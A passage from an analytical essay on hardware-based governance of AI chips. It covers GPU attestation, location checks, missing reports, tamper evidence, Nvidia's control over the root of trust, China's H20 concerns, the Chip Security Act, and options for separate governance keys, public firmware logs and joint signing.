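They also used 168 internet measurement points to place the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The closest point got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds. That puts the server within 79 km of that point at the speed of light in optical fibre, or within about 119 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. The replies came from the server's network connection, so they locate the server and not the GPU.

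Alpay and Alpay suggest that the timing map could tie the GPU to that location, since a substitute GPU elsewhere would produce a different map. That holds if the operator runs the program honestly. An operator and tenant acting together could probably record the map and resubmit it after the GPU had gone, because the hashes show only that nobody has changed the data since. The regulator could prevent this by having the program run inside a TEE, but the evidence would then depend on the root again. The method is most useful for tenants renting cheaper GPUs that have no attestation, and as an extra on-site check for inspectors.

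It also reduces privacy. If two chips of the same model do have different maps, any tenant that can run a program on a GPU can recognise that GPU later, even if Nvidia hides its serial number behind short-lived keys.

### When no report arrives

An operator can stop a report without stealing a key, simply by unplugging a cable. Designers of confidential systems mostly set this problem aside. Chantasantitam and colleagues put denial of service out of scope, as Nvidia does, and Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a host can cut the power or refuse to run their program.

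A tenant that receives no report can withhold its key, but a regulator has to decide in advance how to treat missing reports. If it ignores them, a smuggler can avoid detection by not reporting. If it treats each one as a violation, it will accuse many honest operators. Suppose 1% of GPUs fail to report on an average day because of repairs, network faults or outages at the verification service. A regulator watching 10,000 GPUs would average 100 missing reports a day, and a handful of smuggled chips would be hard to notice among them.

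Deadlines help separate the cases. The operator might have seven days to explain a gap in reporting and 30 days to produce either a valid report or the GPU. Faulty cards would need a repair or disposal record. A limit on the share of a fleet that can stop reporting at once would prevent an operator from blaming hundreds of gaps on bad luck.

How much silence is tolerable depends on the claim. A smuggled GPU is usually gone for good, so a 30-day wait costs an export auditor some time but not the case. Training is different. In 30 days, 1,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed could perform:

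(3.96 × 10¹⁷) × (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a tenth of the EU's threshold in a single gap, so a rule about training would have to count the unreported hours at full capacity or require other evidence for them.

The regulator could also penalise operators that stop reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes licences that a chip must renew regularly, including a RAND design in which a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Like a tenant, the regulator would then have something to withhold, and an operator that cut off the reports would lose most of the use of its chips. But a long network failure could also disable an honest company's servers, and whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's computing. Nvidia's GPUs have no such mechanism, and Samar Ansari, the survey's author, expects many governments to refuse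 one that a single state controls.

Until something like it exists, a missing report is mainly a reason to send an inspector. It is still useful because the regulator knows where to look.

### Evidence of tampering instead of perfect resistance

Ansari's alternative to tamper-proof chips sets a different standard for each kind of attacker. Against companies and well-funded private groups, it only has to make cheating cost more than complying. Against states, it only has to ensure that cheating leaves evidence that someone can find later, through inspections, by cutting open sample chips, or from inconsistencies in a registry. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can't physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material but have a good chance of noticing.

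Ansari considers signed firmware and secure boot sufficient in principle against commercial companies. That still looks right for the GPU's own identity, but TEE.fail has weakened the argument for anything that depends on the processor's report. Its equipment costs far less than one data-centre GPU, so an ordinary company could afford physical attacks on Intel and AMD servers. The risk of losing its licence and its supply of chips might deter such a company, but that risk depends on somebody discovering the attack.

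The standard does not fully protect against well-funded private groups that recover a key from the signals a chip leaks. A seal shows that someone has opened a box, but an attack that reads signals from outside the chip may leave its package intact, so an inspector who examined the GPU afterwards might find nothing. Seals and cameras would therefore have to cover the whole server, including the processor and memory, and someone would have to witness each repair. These measures are practical for a few sensitive clusters but would be a serious burden on a cloud company with tens of thousands of machines.

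The argument that states would struggle to forge the evidence depends on the number of chips. Even if a government laboratory could edit or probe one chip a day, it would need more than two years for 800 GPUs. This is persuasive for claims about large numbers of chips, but less so for claims about what a tenant ran, because someone with a few stolen processor keys might be able to sign for a whole cluster unless the verifier checks that each server has its own key. States can also refuse inspections, which would prevent anyone from looking for evidence of tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can inspect only where governments have agreed to let it in.

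Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states. A backdoor added during design, manufacture or packaging would be in every chip of a production run. No seal would be broken and the chips would all match, so inspectors would have to take samples apart and compare them with a trusted design.

The standard also suits regulators better than tenants. If an inspector discovers in June that someone opened a server in March, the regulator can still fine the operator or stop its next shipment. But the tenant's weights may already have been copied, and a penalty can't undo that.

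## Who controls the root and whether governance needs its own

Nvidia could forge a chip's reports without opening the chip or breaking into a server, as an attacker would have to, because it holds the keys that make a report count as genuine. The sixth condition for a shared root is that the tenant and the regulator both accept whoever holds those keys. In practice, they would have to accept both Nvidia and the US government, which has legal authority over Nvidia.

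### What the chip maker can do

Nvidia has five powers over its root of trust. No public evidence shows that it has misused any of them, so the table lists only what the design would allow.

| Power | What it could do to a tenant | What it could do to another state |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying device keys | Vouch for a fake GPU that gives away the weights | Vouch for chips that are somewhere else |
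| Signing firmware | Release firmware that leaks data | Release firmware that slows or disables chips |
| Publishing reference measurements | Approve harmful firmware | Make a country's older GPUs fail attestation |
| Running the verification service | Return a false "pass", or record who checks which chip | Refuse service, or pass the records to a rival government |
| Revoking certificates | Stop the key broker from releasing the tenant's key | End confidential computing on chosen chips |

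The most direct way to steal from a tenant is to get a fake device certified. Suppose the operator in the running example replaces one of the eight GPUs with a device that imitates it, and Nvidia certifies the device's key. The tenant's virtual machine still runs on a genuine processor, and the processor's report is true. But the virtual machine agrees on encryption keys with the imitation and sends it part of the model. The processor can't prevent this because it has no independent way to recognise a genuine GPU.

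Secure boot only checks that Nvidia signed the firmware, so it would accept harmful firmware that Nvidia had signed. Gu and colleagues note that the GSP's firmware usually comes bundled with the driver, so a routine software update can change it. The new firmware would produce new measurements, and a tenant with its own list of accepted values would notice. But most tenants get those values from Nvidia, which could publish new ones to match. Most of the firmware is closed source, so outsiders can usually tell that it has changed but not what the change does.

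Nvidia also has to keep its reference values current. In Intel's sample result, the certificates behind those values expire in October and December 2027. If Nvidia didn't renew them, a strict verifier would probably start rejecting a GPU that hadn't changed.

The verification services produce records as well as verification results. In the privacy notice for its reference-value service, Nvidia says it collects IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. It promises to delete them when it no longer needs them for the service, security or troubleshooting, but sets no time limit. Tenants leave such records even if they verify locally.

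Nvidia could also learn the customer's name through accounts. It announced that its verification, reference-value and revocation services would require a key linked to an Nvidia account from 15 August 2025. Intel's June 2026 documentation still lists the key as optional, but says Nvidia may limit requests without one. Location checks also depend on Nvidia, whose own servers would time the replies, according to The American Bazaar, relaying Reuters.

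Revocation takes effect quickly. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes a service that reports the status of device certificates in real time, and its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* describes a revoked driver or VBIOS as "no longer usable". The GPU itself keeps working after Nvidia revokes its certificate, but the next time the tenant restarts its virtual machine, the key broker will refuse to release the key, and the confidential work can't continue.

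Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that the US government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully. He also committed the company to sharing information with the government. If the government ordered Nvidia to hand over its verification records, tenants would have no technical way of finding out, but they would soon notice if it ordered Nvidia to revoke certificates. An order to certify a fake GPU would do a tenant the most harm, but it would need an operator's help and could leave signed evidence. A tenant that only wants to hide its weights from a cloud company may accept these risks, but a government that considers the United States a rival probably won't.

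### China's questions about the H20

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over the H20, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia sells in China. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. It demanded an explanation and supporting documents. The Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales about two weeks earlier.

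Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's statement. The statement refers to "serious security issues" in Nvidia's chips and to US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and it cites American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies are already mature. It does not identify a particular flaw in the H20. Ma (2025), in *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks*, quotes experts who defended the summons as in line with global practice.

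Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published that August, it argued that any built-in switch would be a single point of failure and a gift to hackers. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It distinguished such switches from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's "remote wipe".

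The company's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government's access made users distrust it.

Nvidia's denial may well be true, but the Chinese regulator has no good way to check it. Attestation can show that an H20 runs the firmware Nvidia signed, which doesn't reassure someone who distrusts Nvidia. Nvidia also hasn't explained the 1,042 control registers that stay visible on an H100 in confidential mode. A regulator could ask what those registers do without accusing anyone.

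Martin reports that Nvidia is requiring neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which it first offered as opt-in software. This makes Nvidia's distinction between hardware controls and optional software less clear.

### Would location checks make chips less secure?

The Chip Security Act, one of the US proposals behind China's complaint, would require a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that the bill as introduced in 2025 could make chips easier to attack. Nvidia sells the same chips at home and abroad, so a flaw in the mechanism could reveal the location of chips in American military or government systems. Attackers might also find a way to disable the chips. The Senate version of the bill asked officials to study how to modify illegally acquired chips, which could lead to a kill switch. Any weakness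 might remain in older chips for years.

The Center also doubts that location checks would work. Operators could fake some kinds of location data, and even a true location doesn't show who owns the server. A server in Singapore might belong to Microsoft or to a shell company working for a Chinese developer.

The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that chip makers could add timed location checks through a software update. The software would use the authenticated channels that already carry attestation, run separately from the tenant's work, and be unable to see data or slow the chip. It would locate a chip to within about 50 miles. Companies would hold the results and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The fund also says that the power readings operators already collect reveal more than a chip's location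 does. That is probably right for a tenant that wants to hide when it is training a model.

The fund has the better argument on the narrow technical question. Signing a nonce reveals no weights and gives nobody control of the GPU, so it is much less dangerous than the Clipper chip, which was designed to let the government read messages. But confidential mode closes the operator's usual path to the GPU. Location checks would have to go through the tenant's virtual machine or a new channel in the firmware, and a new channel would give attackers another place to look for flaws.

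The Center's worry about later additions is also reasonable. The clause the fund quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring kill switches, although the fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" them. Foster has already said he will introduce a stricter bill next year. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), that bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, which the system would verify before the chip could connect. A database of chip locations would also be worth stealing, whether companies or the government held it.

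### Four ways to divide the root

Suppose the tenant's eight GPUs are B200s in Kuala Lumpur. While the tenant is running its model, an export regulator asks whether the GPUs are still there. Another regulator wants the result of a safety test on the model.

In the simplest design, each GPU uses one key for everything and responds to the export regulator, through the tenant's virtual machine, with the same kind of report that the tenant uses. The B200 can already produce these reports, so most of the work would be in software, but the reports would also give the regulator the driver version and the chips' permanent certificates. A checking program runs the safety test. Anyone who stole a GPU's key could deceive both the tenant and the regulator.

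One root could instead support separate keys. At start-up, the GPU would include each key's purpose in the calculation:

audit key = *f*(fused secret, firmware measurements, "audit")

tenant key = *f*(fused secret, firmware measurements, "tenant")

The firmware would let the audit key sign only a nonce and the chip's serial number. The tenant key would use a short-lived certificate and sign a full report that omits the serial number. In the example, the regulator gets eight serial numbers that do not appear in the tenant's logs. The checking program would run as before.

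If the chip derived separate tenant and governance keys from its fused secret, a thief couldn't use a stolen tenant key to answer an export audit, but one who had the fused secret could still derive both keys. Tenants would also have to trust Nvidia's firmware to enforce the limits on each key's use. TPMs have long separated their keys, so doing the same here looks like an engineering task that needs no new science.

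A governance processor would have its own root of trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the FlexHEG designers recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs, so that the public can inspect the logic. In the example, eight of these processors provide attestations to the export regulator, while the GPUs' own keys are used only for the tenant. A sealed enclosure has to hold each processor and its GPU together, or the operator could leave the processors in Kuala Lumpur and ship the GPUs to China.

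A governance processor that only signs serial numbers and timed replies doesn't need to see the tenant's work. One that counts operations or checks training data does, so the tenant would have to trust it with secrets as well. The safety test would still need the existing TEE to hide the weights from the operator. The sealed enclosures would also be expensive. Their designers say early versions may have to compromise on security, and strong physical protection could take several years. Some versions would permanently disable the chip after detecting an intrusion, so a false alarm could destroy a GPU.

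The last design uses no evidence from the chips. An inspector visits Kuala Lumpur, finds the eight GPUs and compares their serial numbers with the sales records. The tenant's weights stay where they are, but the safety test must be run some other way, such as by an auditor in the tenant's office. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act calls only for "periodic" audits, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before each one. She claims no legal expertise, but her objection is sound, and random visits would address it.

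Inspections create a risk for tenants. The attacks on Intel and AMD processors described earlier need physical access to the server, which an inspector has. Someone the tenant trusts should therefore watch the inspection.

| Design | Tenant secrecy | Strength of evidence | What one theft can break | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key, one report | Weights hidden; chip and driver details exposed | Good for identity; depends on the processor for workloads | Both uses of the chip | Low | Parts exist; nobody has tested the whole |
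| One root, separate keys | Better, if the firmware enforces the limits | The same | One use if a key leaks; both if the fused secret does | Moderate | Needs new firmware, perhaps new chips |
| Separate governance root | Good for location; worse if the processor sees the work | Potentially the strongest | Usually one use | High | Needs research and new hardware |
| Inspection and records only | Good, with supervised visits | Strong on the day of a visit; weak for workloads | No governance key to steal | High for large fleets | Available now |

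### Limiting whoever holds the keys

Local verification prevents Nvidia from returning a false verdict, but Nvidia still controls reference values and revocation. Tenants also have to set up local verification deliberately. In Nvidia's reference design for containers, the tenant can run its own key broker, but a broker set up according to Nvidia's instructions calls Nvidia's remote verification service.

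Adding verifiers helps less if they all rely on the same information. Suppose a key broker requires two out of three verifiers to approve a GPU. If all three accept Nvidia's certificates and download the same reference values, they will catch a mistake in one verifier but not a fake GPU that Nvidia has certified. A more independent verifier would build the firmware from source code, which Nvidia would have to provide, and calculate the expected measurements itself.

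Public logs address the risk of special firmware for a single target. Nvidia would add a hash of every firmware release to a public list, and verifiers would reject any release that wasn't on it. Websites' certificates already use logs of this kind. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. With four entries:

top hash = *h*(*h*(*a*, *b*), *h*(*c*, *d*))

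To prove that *a* is in the log, the log's operator supplies *b* and *h*(*c*, *d*), and the verifier recalculates the top hash. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs only about 20 hashes. Changing an old entry would change the top hash. Verifiers have to compare top hashes with each other, or the operator could show different people different versions of the log.

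If Nvidia had to record every firmware version it signs in a public log, it could not secretly sign one for a single tenant's server. The log wouldn't show that the firmware is safe, but researchers could analyze the firmware if Nvidia also had to publish the file. A similar log of device certificates would expose fake GPUs, because a regulator could compare the number of entries with the number of chips that left the factory.

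Joint signing goes further by requiring approval from more than one party. Suppose Nvidia and two independent laboratories can each sign firmware. In a given year, each has a 1% chance of signing something harmful, and each has a 5% chance of being unavailable when a security fix is urgent. If these risks are independent, the results are:

| Signatures required | Chance of harmful firmware passing | Chance of delaying an urgent fix |
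|---|---|---|
| One, from Nvidia | 1% | 5% |
| Any two of the three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

Two out of three is clearly the best rule here, although the figures are invented. The assumption that the laboratories are independent matters more than the exact figures. Two laboratories in the same country could receive the same government order, and a laboratory that can't read the source code adds little by signing.

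Today's GPUs check only Nvidia's signature at start-up, so requiring a second signature in hardware would probably need new chips. A verifier could require a second signature sooner by rejecting any reference values that a second party hadn't signed. The tenant's broker would then withhold its key if the firmware's reference values lacked that signature, even if the GPU accepted the firmware.

Some proposals would require joint signatures from every party, or from a majority of governments, to approve individual training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. No prototype exists, and the designers haven't settled who would sign or what would happen if one party stopped responding. Jointly approving an occasional firmware release is much easier and doesn't give foreign governments a veto over a company's daily work.

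### The best case for one root, and for two

Tenants can't avoid trusting Nvidia, because its firmware handles their weights whatever regulators do. A second root would add another party to trust without removing the first. It would also protect only new hardware, while separate keys under the existing root could arrive much sooner and keep most of an export audit's information out of tenants' logs. BIS and Nvidia answer to the same government, so BIS has little reason to want a second root for its audits. For BIS audits, one root with separate keys looks like the better choice.

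The case for two roots is strongest when the parties disagree about who should control the evidence. A Chinese regulator is unlikely to accept Nvidia's signature as proof of what American companies are doing, but it might accept one from an open design that its own engineers had examined. The same governance processor could accompany chips from AMD, Google or Huawei, so inspectors would get the same kind of evidence for all of them. If somebody broke the governance root, regulators could revoke its keys without interrupting tenants' confidential work. A governance processor that attested only location would hold nothing that could decrypt a tenant's weights.

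An open design doesn't settle who controls the second root, because the factory could build something different and whoever installs the keys could keep copies. Rival governments would need to choose the key holders together and take sample processors apart to compare them with the design. Until they agree to that, inspection is the only one of the four designs that doesn't require either side to accept the other's signing keys.
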